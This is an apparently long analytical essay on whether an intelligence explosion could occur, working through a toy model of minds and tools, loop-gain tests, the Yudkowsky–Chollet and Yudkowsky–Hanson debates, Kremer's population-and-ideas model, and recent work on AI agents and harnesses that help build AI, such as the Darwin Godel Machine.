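A toy model makes it easier to see what follows from improving minds as well as tools. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from data. Let *T* be the quality of a society's tools and *M* the ability of its minds, and let the tools improve at the rate

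d*T*/d*t* = *M*ᵃ*T*ᵇ

Both start at 1. The exponents are elasticities, so toolmaking goes about *b*% faster if the tools are 1% better and about *a*% faster if the minds are 1% better.

First suppose that the minds never change. *M* stays at 1 and drops out of the equation, so only *b* matters. Then suppose instead that the minds improve by the same rule as the tools. *M* and *T* are then always equal, and each grows at the rate *T*ᵃ⁺ᵇ. In both cases the solution is

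*T* = (1 + (1 − *n*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *n*))

where *n* is *b* if the minds are fixed and *a* + *b* if they improve. With *a* and *b* both equal to 0.6 and fixed minds, the tools reach 2.6^2.5, or about 10.9, at time 4. If the minds improve too, *n* is 1.2, and minds and tools both reach 3,125 at time 4. At time 5 the formula gives infinity.

| Exponents | Minds | *n* | Tools at time 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
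| *a* = *b* = 0.6 | Fixed | 0.6 | 10.9 | Keep growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| *a* = *b* = 0.6 | Improving | 1.2 | 3,125 | Diverge at time 5 |
| *a* = *b* = 0.4 | Fixed | 0.4 | 7.7 | Keep growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| *a* = *b* = 0.4 | Improving | 0.8 | 18.9 | Keep growing, at a falling percentage rate |
| *b* = 1.1 | Fixed | 1.1 | 165 | Diverge at time 10 |

The number *n* plays the role of the loop gain here. When it is below 1, the tools keep improving, unlike the compiler, because the minds keep working on them, but the advantage from a head start shrinks. If *a* and *b* are 0.6 and the minds are fixed, tools that start 1% better are only about 0.4% better at time 4 than they would otherwise have been. If the minds improve too, and both minds and tools start 1% better, the advantage grows to about 5%.

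Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar test for AI research. He asks whether a small extra gain in capability grows or shrinks as it passes through successive rounds of development, which depends on

*R* = χ*a*/σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research (not the exponent in the toy model), χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and other obstacles, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Suppose a small step forward could raise productivity by 3%, half of that benefit survives, and the same step makes further progress 2% harder. Then *R* is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, and the extra gain fades.

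Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of a high loop gain. In the toy model with *a* and *b* at 0.6, fixing minds at 2 instead of 1 roughly doubles the quality of the tools at time 4, from 10.9 to about 22, but *n* is still 0.6 and their quality never diverges. Burtsev finds the same for hiring and spending, which speed up research in his basic model without changing whether gains amplify. Conversely, a system whose *R* has just risen above 1 may improve quite slowly at first.

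No real quantity becomes infinite, so a formula that diverges has stopped being a good description. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts, in which growth accelerates until something runs out. Software that already uses its hardware at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency. Burtsev shows that a limit on what a given approach can achieve eventually brings *R* back below 1, though a new approach may raise the limit.

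### Fixed factors and names

The toy model's predictions don't depend on whether *M* is called a mind. A follower of Clark and Chalmers could call *T* the outer part of the mind and *M* its biological core. She would say that the mind has improved itself in the first row of the table, while Yudkowsky would say that it has only improved its tools. Both would predict 10.9 at time 4, as would someone who accepts Chollet's slogan "We are our tools."

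Reclassifying a part of the system causes errors if we don't change the equations to match. For example, if we count notebooks as part of the mind but still treat the mind as fixed, we will underestimate progress, because notebooks are getting better. A critic can make the opposite mistake by observing that the whole system of people and tools improves itself but forgetting that one part of it still doesn't change.

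That part is what I. J. Good's successors should care about, and a more neutral name for it than "protected level" is "fixed factor", meaning an input to progress that progress itself does not increase or improve. One can tell whether the brain is a fixed factor by checking only that progress depends on it and doesn't change it, without having to decide whether it does the optimizing, as the term "protected level" would require.

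Some fixed factors do no searching but still slow improvement. Suppose the battery company has to charge and discharge each new battery for six months to find out whether it lasts. That wait delays every round of improvement, and Burtsev shows that such delays limit how fast gains can amplify. If *R* is 1.5 and a round takes six months, an advantage can't double in much less than ten months, however many chemists the company hires. Yudkowsky would leave the wait out of the protected level because it does none of the optimizing, but it still matters for a forecast.

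How much a fixed factor matters depends on whether other things can make up for it. In the toy model, enough improvement in *T* can always compensate for a fixed *M*. Cunningham and colleagues give a case where compensation is limited, in which a job has two necessary parts whose costs add up. If each part accounts for half the cost and one becomes ten times cheaper, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times cheaper. If that part becomes free, the total cost halves, and improving that part further can't reduce it. Yudkowsky's account of the writer and her typewriter describes a bottleneck of this kind.

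The table shows that freeing a fixed factor can make a large difference. With exponents of 0.6, it turns slowing growth into an explosion. With exponents of 0.4, it more than doubles the quality of the tools at time 4 but doesn't cause an explosion. Freeing the mind is therefore not sufficient for an explosion. EURISKO, a real system, could change its own rules and still stalled. Freeing the mind is not necessary either, because with *b* at 1.1 the tools diverge while the minds stay unchanged.

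The evidence for the two halves of that conclusion is not equally good. Economists have not found an industry like the one in the last row. Cunningham and colleagues report that in traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the equivalent of *b* is well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more research effort. If this holds for tools in general, then tools alone won't produce an explosion, and it matters whether some other factor can start to improve. This is the strongest argument for Yudkowsky's side. But that factor could be the number of minds, which grew for most of human history, or the money available for research, rather than the design of a mind.

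### Where the inputs come from

Renaming the parts of a system doesn't change its path, but the loop gain of one part depends on which part we pick. Suppose two laboratories work on similar problems. An improvement in either one leads to 0.7 as much further improvement in the same laboratory in the next round, and 0.5 as much in the other, which reads its papers and buys its software. An improvement of 1 in the first laboratory therefore leads to a total improvement of 1.2 in the next round. In the round after that, the two laboratories improve by 0.74 and 0.70, a total of 1.44. So *k* is 0.7 for each laboratory by itself but 1.2 for the pair.

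Burtsev proves that, for any number of laboratories, every laboratory can be below the threshold while the network is above it. The two AIs that rewrite each other's code are an extreme case. Neither can improve itself, so each alone has a loop gain of zero, but the pair could have any loop gain. The test is to put the effects of each part on every other part into a matrix and find its dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which repeated rounds eventually multiply an improvement. Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of test when several inputs to AI research grow together, and they roughly estimate that AI research is still below the threshold.

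Where we draw the boundary affects how much we can learn from Engelbart. Yudkowsky's discount from 50% to 0.5% depends on counting only what the laboratory made for itself. If we draw the boundary around the whole computer industry, nearly all the progress in computing happens inside it, and the discount almost disappears, although the tools are the same. Yudkowsky agrees that computer mice eventually took over the world, in a "broad slow cascade" that became part of ordinary economic growth. The low figure for the laboratory explains why Engelbart's team didn't leave everyone else behind, but it isn't evidence that using tools to improve tools has weak effects overall.

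Which figure to use depends on the question. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a single project could race ahead of the rest of the world, which depends on the project's own loop gain. In "Total Nano Domination", written the day after the Engelbart post, he argued that gains can compound only through what a project does itself. A company that buys its chips from Intel has to wait for Intel to improve them. Similarly, he argued, a self-copying factory that can build 99% of itself may still need somebody else to supply one expensive chip. He doubted that making chips and electricity in-house would have been enough for Engelbart. But he thought an AI might be different, because it could take over more and more of the intellectual work that a company normally gets from outsiders.

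If better tools bring in more money, a project can spend it on more researchers and equipment, which adds another feedback loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine loops of this kind with those between fields of research, and find that growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas. But there are limits to how far a single firm can grow by selling things to buy inputs. Yudkowsky gives the example of the investor Warren Buffett, who compounded higher returns than the economy's for decades without taking over the world.

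The loop gain of the whole network matters more for predicting whether civilization as a whole will accelerate. Hanson expected innovations to leak from one project to the next, as they usually have among humans, and he saw this as a reason to doubt that any one AI would get far ahead. This is a good reason, but the same leaks also lift the two laboratories above the threshold. If each kept its discoveries secret, both would have a loop gain of 0.7, and an improvement in either would lead to smaller and smaller further improvements.

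## Whether civilization's self-improvement counts against an explosion

The widest boundary anybody could usefully draw takes in every laboratory, along with the schools, libraries and power stations that laboratories rely on. Chollet drew it there in 2017, in an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that civilization is the thing that becomes more intelligent, that it has been improving itself for a long time, and that it has not exploded. Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded.)

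### The case from civilization

Chollet's argument has roughly five steps:

1. Most of humanity's ability to solve problems lies in shared tools, knowledge and institutions, not in individual brains.
2. The system that includes all of these already improves itself.
3. It improves at a steady pace and has not exploded.
4. An AI with a better brain would be one more improved part of the same system.
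5. So better brains will not turn steady progress into an explosion.

He illustrates the first step with a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and nothing to read. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of artifacts. In their terms, that person lacked techne. Human intelligence has not changed much, so nearly all the growth in what people can do must be growth in techne.

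For the second step, Chollet points to robots that build better robots, empires that use conquered land to conquer more, and investors who reinvest their profits. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a more detailed example from the software engineer Ramez Naam, written in 2010. Intel's engineers design chips with the help of computers. Better chips make those computers faster, so they can simulate more of the next chip and take over more of the work from people. Naam considers Intel a superhuman intelligence, since no unaided person could do what its people and computers do together, and he thinks it plainly improves itself. Yet Intel's growth slowed as it got larger, and so did Google's. Naam concluded that negative feedback tends to catch up with positive feedback. Vinding adds that even such companies are tiny parts of the world economy and depend on the rest of it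 for nearly everything.

Company growth is an odd measure of self-improvement. A firm that already sells most of the world's PC processors can't keep growing much faster than the PC market, however good its chips become. Research productivity is better evidence for Naam's point. Thorstad cites economists who found that Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry put vastly more labour and money into research. Over that time, the progress from a given amount of research fell eighteenfold. Chip designers had better and better tools, some of which they had made themselves, but each further step still took more research.

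The systems view alone does not favour sceptics. Engelbart held it and hoped the gains would compound. Chollet bases his conclusion on the claim that progress is steady and on treating AI as just another part of the system.

### Brains and what surrounds them

Chollet also doubts on theoretical grounds that improving a brain alone could get very far. The "no free lunch" theorem says that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that intelligence is always specialized for particular problems, such as those of being an octopus or being human. He therefore expects tuning the brain alone to achieve little, like speeding up one conveyor belt in a factory.

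Yudkowsky replies that we don't live in an average of all possible worlds. His example is a rule, due to Laplace, for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 151/227, or about two thirds. A rule built for one particular coin would do slightly better with that coin and badly with most others, whereas Laplace's rule soon does well with any of them. A person is more general still, and would see the pattern if the coin kept landing heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would only approach a one-third chance of heads on every flip. Some problem-solvers therefore do well in a wider range of surroundings than others, and "general intelligence" need not mean more than that. This seems a complete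 answer to the theorem, but it leaves open how much of a scientist's ability comes from her education and equipment.

Chollet has better evidence that brains like ours are not enough on their own. He notes that children who grow up without human company never acquire normal language. The historical record also supports him. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Even if modern brains are only 40,000 years old, as some researchers think, people had them for 30,000 years before anyone farmed.

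Yudkowsky's counterexample is the board game Go. Human masters learn from a huge stock of recorded games and from stronger players, and no human could reinvent all of it alone. AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind, started with none of those games and passed the best human players after playing itself for three days. A single system could therefore do without at least one body of knowledge that took a civilization centuries to build. But Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate perfectly, and an AI can't learn whether a battery will last by playing against itself.

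Human ability depends on both the brain and its surroundings, so it can't easily be divided between them. A forecaster needs to know what would happen if one improved while the other stayed the same. Chollet claims that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster and have computers, but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. They would waste much of that speed waiting for their programs to run. Yudkowsky guesses that progress would still be 50 times faster, whereas giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold.

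Those numbers are guesses, but Chollet's claim implies that the first should be close to one, which is hard to believe. Thorstad's figures on chips also count against the claim, since the industry would hardly have needed so many more researchers if their thinking were not a bottleneck. Chollet later founded a laboratory, Ndea, which according to The Decoder aims to speed up scientific progress by building AI as flexible and inventive as a human programmer. Presumably he thinks that a shortage of minds is holding science back. That is consistent with his argument against an explosion, since science could speed up without one.

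### One player against the world

Yudkowsky also thinks Chollet overrates what people achieve by working together. He cites a 1999 chess game that the champion Garry Kasparov played over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people took part at some point, and about 5,000 voted on a typical move. Four young chess stars and another master advised them. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never worked so hard in his life. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that Kasparov had 10¹⁴ synapses and his opponents had 10¹⁸ in total.

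Yudkowsky blames the World team's loss to Kasparov on how little one brain can pass to another. A player who had analysed a position could not copy her state of mind into a hundred other people and have each explore a slightly different line. She had to describe her thoughts in words, and her readers had to work most of them out again. Several copies of an AI might not have this problem. Yudkowsky later added a footnote admitting that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' forum during the game. This weakens the evidence a good deal, because Kasparov had their ideas as well as his own.

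Later games of this kind have had mixed results. In 2024 the former champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 29 days, as Andrew Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. A year later Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, could only draw with a crowd of 143,000. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the crowd had five coaches and cast 508,000 votes in six weeks, or about 16,000 a move. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a move that would have lost a piece, and it fell 700 votes short of being chosen.

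These games are good evidence that thousands of people voting are not thousands of times better than one expert. But chess is close to the worst case for a crowd, because each move is a single decision that can't be divided among people. A company designing a chip can give each part to a different team. Kasparov had also learned from coaches, opponents and two centuries of chess books, so his skill didn't come from his brain alone. The result therefore counts against adding more people, but hardly at all against the tools and institutions that Chollet thinks matter most.

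Yudkowsky believes science has the same trouble. In his judgment, the world changed about as much from 1930 to 1970 as from 1970 to 2010, although there were far more scientists in the later period. Problems may be getting harder, or discoveries may have to come one after another, leaving extra scientists with nothing useful to do. Or the fault may lie with people, because old scientists cling to old theories, funding committees back the wrong projects, and a firm of ten often seems as inventive as a firm of ten thousand. He concedes that the first two reasons would slow down a large number of AIs just as much. He favours the explanations that blame people, but says the sociology of science is not really his field.

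### Loops with different speeds

Yudkowsky grants that civilization is recursively self-improving if the term covers "any positive feedback loop whatsoever", but a nuclear bomb would then qualify too. He accuses Chollet of a fallacy he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". His parody of it argues that hydrogen bombs and supernovas both release energy by fusing light elements, and governments have kept hydrogen bombs under control, so there is no need to worry about a supernova.

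The reactor that Fermi built in Chicago is a more useful comparison because it can be quantified. At its *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubled in about 1,155 generations, which took two minutes. Most neutrons appear as soon as an atom splits, but about 0.6% come later, from the breakdown of short-lived fragments. Without these late neutrons the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as they appeared. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Two loops with the same gain can therefore differ more than a thousandfold in speed.

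Civilization's loop also has slow steps, such as producing new researchers, who need more than twenty years of care and schooling before they discover anything and have to learn from the beginning what their teachers already knew. Yudkowsky asks why humans' use of tools to think should mean slow progress for an AI with a fast, permanent connection to its own tools. Steps like this give no reason to expect slow progress from such an AI, but a faster connection won't help much where the slow step is a six-month battery test.

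Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, accepts much of Chollet's picture but rejects his conclusion. In a blog post about the essay, Barak writes that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use it to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects the acceleration to continue, mainly because people will keep using their tools and knowledge to make better ones. He and Chollet agree that civilization is the thing that improves, but disagree about whether the historical record shows it speeding up.

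### Whether progress has been linear

Chollet says scientific progress has been roughly linear. In his view, physicists made about as much progress from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950, and mathematics was advancing no faster in 2017 than in 1920. He adds in a later interview (AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, whose transcript is patchy) that the growing number of scientific papers is not evidence against this, because it measures the resources that science consumes.

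He also turns this into a general law. No complex system in the real world, he says, grows by a constant factor in each period, as in

*X*(*t* + 1) = *aX*(*t*), with *a* > 1

Yudkowsky answers that world GDP refutes this law. The economy has grown roughly exponentially for a long time, so every input it needed has either kept up or been replaceable. He is right about the law, but he largely agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has looked linear, and blames human bureaucracy for it.

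However, exponential growth is not an explosion, since even money reinvested at 1% a year grows exponentially. GDP growth is enough to refute Chollet's law, but it does not support the idea that growth will take off.

Part of this dispute is about units. Chip capacity has grown exponentially if one counts transistors and linearly if one counts doublings. Progress in physics has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what would show Chollet's comparison of the two half-centuries to be wrong. The choice of unit matters less over longer periods, because by any reasonable measure progress looks faster in the last 10,000 years, which brought farming, metalworking, writing and cities, than in the tens of thousands of years before.

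### People, ideas and more people

Population does have an obvious unit, and estimates of it go back a million years. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, the economist Michael Kremer (1993) used them to test a feedback loop in which people have ideas, ideas let the land feed more people, and more people have more ideas.

He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. If *A* is the level of technology and *p* the population, technology then grows at the rate

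(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *gp*

where *g* is the inventiveness of each person. He also assumes, following Thomas Malthus, that population rises until income per head falls back to the level at which births and deaths balance. How many people that allows depends on how quickly the land becomes crowded. If land's share of output is a third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, population is proportional to *A*³, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people. Population must then grow three times as fast as technology in percentage terms:

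(d*p*/d*t*)/*p* = 3*gp*

Under exponential growth, the percentage stays the same as the population gets bigger. Here, a population that doubles also doubles its growth rate.

The estimates fit this surprisingly well. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 B.C. to 10,000 B.C., by 0.037% from then until the year 1, by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600, and by 2% in the 1960s. In Kremer's basic regression, each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth. The regression accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates, though this falls to 62% when he allows for the unevenness of the data. The early figures are archaeologists' guesses, but Kremer argues that random errors in them would hide the pattern rather than create it.

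He has a second test that doesn't depend on trends over time. When the ice melted around 10,000 B.C., the rising sea cut several regions off from one another. People in all of them had similar tools at first. If more people means more ideas, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Europeans had just re-established contact.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
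|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 407 | 4.85 |
| The Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |

Technology followed the same order. The Aztecs and Maya had cities and elaborate calendars but were behind the Old World. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, and Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which is smaller than Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the water rose. The chance of getting the first four regions in the right order by luck is 1 in 24. But four regions is a small sample, and the larger ones also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Kremer's equation also predicted a population density for the Americas that was only about a sixth of the estimated figure.

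Both tests support Chollet's first step. The people in these regions had the same kind of brain, and what they could do depended heavily on how many others they could learn from. But the tests count against his claim of steady progress. A population whose growth is proportional to its square reaches infinity on a definite date. With Kremer's coefficient and the 3 billion people alive in 1960, that date is 2023.

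The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a similar calculation in 1960 and got Friday, 13 November 2026. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, says the exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. On such a curve, each doubling takes half the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that by the end of 2025 the population should have been doubling every six months.

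It wasn't, and there are now a little over 8 billion people. Growth rates peaked in the 1960s, just as von Foerster's paper came out, but his curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Famine didn't cause the slowdown. Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than people could multiply, so incomes rose instead of falling back, and richer people chose to have fewer children. The global birth rate is now about half what it was in 1960.

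Thorstad uses this case to warn against extrapolating from a curve, and the warning is sound. Population growth accelerated for a very long time and then stopped accelerating, which someone looking only at the curve would not have predicted. But the same case is a problem for the claim that civilization has improved itself without ever being on an explosive path, because by Kremer's account it was on one for most of its history. This was almost impossible to notice at first, since a population growing at 0.00073% a year takes about 95,000 years to double.

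The reason the loop broke also matters. In the essay *1960* (Alexander, 2019), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that growth slowed because more wealth stopped producing more people, and that AI could restart the loop by turning money into researchers. People who get richer may want fewer children, but a company that gets richer has no similar reason to run fewer copies of a useful program. Some other limit might still stop an AI loop.

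### Hanson's test of the two levels

Kremer's model produces thousands of years of acceleration without any change to the brain, so the great accelerations of the past may have had nothing to do with changes to the optimizer. In June 2008 Hanson tried to check Yudkowsky's account of the two levels against history. He took it to imply that the largest increases in growth came with natural selection and human culture, that smaller ones came with cells, sex, writing and science, and that everything else mattered less.

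For the distant past, Hanson used a list of the most dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), bacteria that grow in filaments (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction among such cells (1.1 billion) and multicellular animals (0.6 billion). Yudkowsky would perhaps count two of the five, cells and sex, as improvements to the optimizer. The arrival of human culture is far less noticeable in the fossil record than any of the five. Hanson admitted that fossils are a poor record and claimed only that they didn't strongly support Yudkowsky's view.

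Hanson thought the recent evidence was clearer. The last three big transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and each raised growth rates by a similar amount, whereas Yudkowsky's account would make the first much bigger than the others. Hanson also thought Yudkowsky was wrong about what caused the transitions. Writing appeared around the same time as farming, but few people could write and what they wrote was little help to farmers. He thought farming began because people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had come and gone in many societies without causing an industrial revolution, and he guessed that industry depended mainly on networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy. His explanations are closer to Kremer's loop than to any change in how individuals think.

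Yudkowsky replied in November that he had never meant to predict growth rates, and that they were the wrong thing to measure. Suppose natural selection produces a wolf that uses 10% more energy and is 20% better at hunting. This better design will replace the old one, but if the supply of rabbits is fixed, there will be fewer wolves. Similarly, an improved weapon is a real invention that may leave fewer people alive. To find out whether sex sped up evolution, Yudkowsky would measure how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He wasn't sure the effect would show up in fossils. Faster selection might produce more species, but sex also keeps a population mixing its genes, which might produce fewer.

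Hanson answered that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had better have some other data. Yudkowsky said that depended on how much he wanted from the abstractions. Biologists can be confident that there are no Precambrian rabbit fossils without being able to predict the number of species, and he wanted to ask only easy questions of that sort, such as whether the returns on optimization fall within the narrow range that would allow a smooth takeoff.

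The wolves are a good example, and Yudkowsky is right that growth rates are an imperfect measure of how well something searches. But if his defence means that history can't count against the claim that changes to the optimizer begin new and faster epochs, then history can't support the claim either, and the epochs were his main illustration of it. Whether AI will take off smoothly also looks like a much harder question than the one about rabbits, since it depends on the size of the returns as well as their general direction.

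Hanson also warned that an AI could have full power to change its own design without having "anything like the wisdom to usefully make such changes". EURISKO was an earlier example. The warning applies however one measures growth.

### The explosion argument inside one system

Suppose, then, that believers in an explosion give Chollet the system he wants and stop asking where minds end. They can still argue as follows:

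1. Progress comes from a single system of people, machines, knowledge and institutions, and feeds back into it.
2. Human minds are a necessary input to this system. They are slow to produce, hard to improve and impossible to copy.
3. AI can do the work of those minds, and the system can use its own output to improve and copy AI.
4. The returns are high enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
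5. No other input becomes a tight limit until growth has gone a long way.
6. So growth accelerates sharply.

None of these steps requires a boundary between minds and tools. The second singles out human minds, but only because of how people produce them. Someone who counts Otto's notebook as part of his mind can still see that notebooks are plentiful and there is only one Otto. The steps depend on which inputs are fixed factors, and this is where Chollet's argument is weakest. A better brain may be one more part of the system, but replacing a part that limits all the others has a much larger effect than replacing one that doesn't.

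Kremer's figures make it possible to see roughly what the fourth step demands. He generalizes his equation for technology to

d*A*/d*t* = *gp*ᵃ*A*ᵇ

This has the same form as the toy model of minds and tools, with the number of people in place of their ability. By combining the long historical record with modern growth rates, he estimates that *a* is about 1.2 and *b* about 0.4. Now suppose that a 1% improvement in technology leads to *m*% more people who can have ideas. Technology then improves at a rate proportional to *A*ⁿ, where

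*n* = *b* + *am*

and growth is explosive in form if *n* is above 1. In Kremer's simple account of the past, *m* was 3, which makes *n* equal to 4. If better technology no longer leads to more people, *m* is 0 and *n* is only 0.4. Better ideas by themselves were never enough, on these estimates, and what made the difference was that they produced more thinkers.

AI could raise *m* again. With Kremer's exponents, any *m* above 0.5 would be enough for an explosion. If 1% better technology lets the world run 1% more AI researchers, *m* is 1 and *n* is 1.6. But if extra researchers add as little as Yudkowsky thinks they do in human science, *a* might be 0.5, and the same *m* would give an *n* of 0.9, which is not explosive. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AIs working together much better than people do. Kremer's exponents describe whole populations over thousands of years, so they may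 be badly wrong for AI research.

Vinding's main objection is to the fifth step. He doubts that software engineers are the main bottleneck. Even if they are, he argues, a million times as many of them would soon run short of hardware and energy, and further progress would again require advancing the whole economy. Whether intelligence can explode would then depend on whether the economy can. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He says this is why the world economy still grows exponentially and didn't run out of wheat in 1200.

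The economy's record supports Vinding more than Yudkowsky supposes. People did find ways around bottlenecks, but they often took decades or centuries, and the economy grew by a few per cent a year at most. An explosion would require AI to remove bottlenecks about as fast as it creates them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether better software alone could lead to better software fast enough for progress to accelerate. If it could, hardware limits would not prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly. Whether it could depends on how much computing power the research itself needs.

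Believers in an explosion who argue this way can no longer say that recursion is new, since people, ideas and tools have been improving one another for as long as there have been people. They also can't treat an AI that rewrites its own code as a special case, because rewriting is just one way to get more or better thinking out of the system. Running a thousand unmodified copies is another, and Yudkowsky would not have counted that as a change to the optimizer's structure.

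If the optimizer and its tools count as one system, the largest loss is Yudkowsky's reason for ignoring the old growth curves, which was that they came from a world in which the optimizer never changed. The curves then measure the system itself, so anyone who expects an explosion has to explain the eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, and sceptics have to explain why population growth kept accelerating for thousands of years.

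## Where the line falls when AI systems help to build AI

When Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about self-improving AI in 2008, their best real example was EURISKO, a program from the 1980s that had stopped finding improvements. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were using their models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of newer models. People in the industry call this recursive self-improvement, though Yudkowsky meant something different by the term.

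### Two meanings of self-improvement

Yudkowsky used "recursive self-improvement" in the narrow sense, in which an AI rewrites its own algorithms. In the wide sense, an AI does an AI researcher's work. It cleans training data, adjusts settings, builds practice tasks and runs tests, usually to improve a different model. Some people call the narrow kind introspective and the wide kind extrospective.

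The narrow kind could be much faster, because the AI wouldn't have to wait for a company to train its successor and would presumably understand what it was changing. Today's models, though, have no special insight into their own weights. A model can learn from its test scores that it loses track of long tasks, but the scores don't show which of its billions of weights to change.

It isn't obvious, though, that such insight would be worth much. AI has advanced through more computing power and through trial and error by researchers who can't read the weights either. A company's AI can improve its successor from the outside in the same way. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) consider a system working alone. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, they argue that an AI probably needs access to a fairly complete description of itself before it can improve itself entirely on its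 own, and they see no evidence that current language models have one. They borrow the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while machines above it can build more complex ones.

Narrow and wide self-improvement could also merge. An AI that was good at interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a model do, could examine a copy of itself, find a faulty part and repair it. Whether the repair was narrow or wide self-improvement would depend on whether the copy counts as the same AI.

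The wide version is older than the companies' research programmes. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a world of AI services that each do some task for people. AI can automate the tasks that make up AI research, so better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The improvement happens across many systems, and none of them has to modify itself. Drexler thought this was the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. He expected strongly self-modifying agents to lose their value just as they became easier to build, because the world would by then have superintelligent services without them.

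Drexler was largely right about how companies would improve AI. They use a development process with many stages rather than leaving a running model to edit itself. He seems to have been less right about the tools, since he thought research automation could use a diverse set of specialized ones, and companies now give much of the work to general-purpose agents. His account counts against the view that an explosion has to begin with an optimizer freeing its own protected level, because it describes a possible explosion without such an optimizer.

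### The model and its harness

A working agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is everything around the model that lets it act. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, list the contents of a harness as tools, context, memory, skills and code. They write the whole system in round *t* as

*A*ₜ = (*M*ₜ, *H*ₜ)

where *M*ₜ is the model with its weights and *H*ₜ is the harness. In each round the method generates a candidate change, gets feedback on it and decides whether to keep it. The process is recursive self-improvement, in their usage, if the system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version both for later tasks and for later modifications.

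Under this boundary, editing a file of instructions is as much self-modification as changing the weights. Someone who thinks of the model as the mind could object that the harness is only its notebook. Zhou and colleagues included both because they wanted to compare methods that change different parts of the system. One method, SEAL, has a model write its own training material, retrains the model on it, and rewards the model for material that improves its performance. Another, RRSI, revises the code, context, memory and skills around a model that never changes. They also include methods in which a separate program writes the changes.

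The harness is a better test case than Otto's notebook because researchers can swap its parts freely. Suppose an old model solves 30% of a set of problems with a plain harness and 45% with a good one, while a new model solves 50% and 60%. The good harness adds 15 points to the old model's score but only 10 to the new one's. So how much of an agent's ability comes from its harness depends on the model.

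### An agent that rewrites its own code

A Gödel machine is a theoretical AI, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that rewrites its own code only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Proofs of this kind are hopelessly difficult for real software. The system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) tests its changes instead. It works roughly like this:

1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, all descended from one original.
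2. It selects an agent from the archive to be a parent.
3. The parent modifies a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on coding problems and adds it to the archive if it does well enough.

The archive matters because the best way to reach a good agent may be to modify a mediocre one. A method that modified only its current best agent would miss these opportunities.

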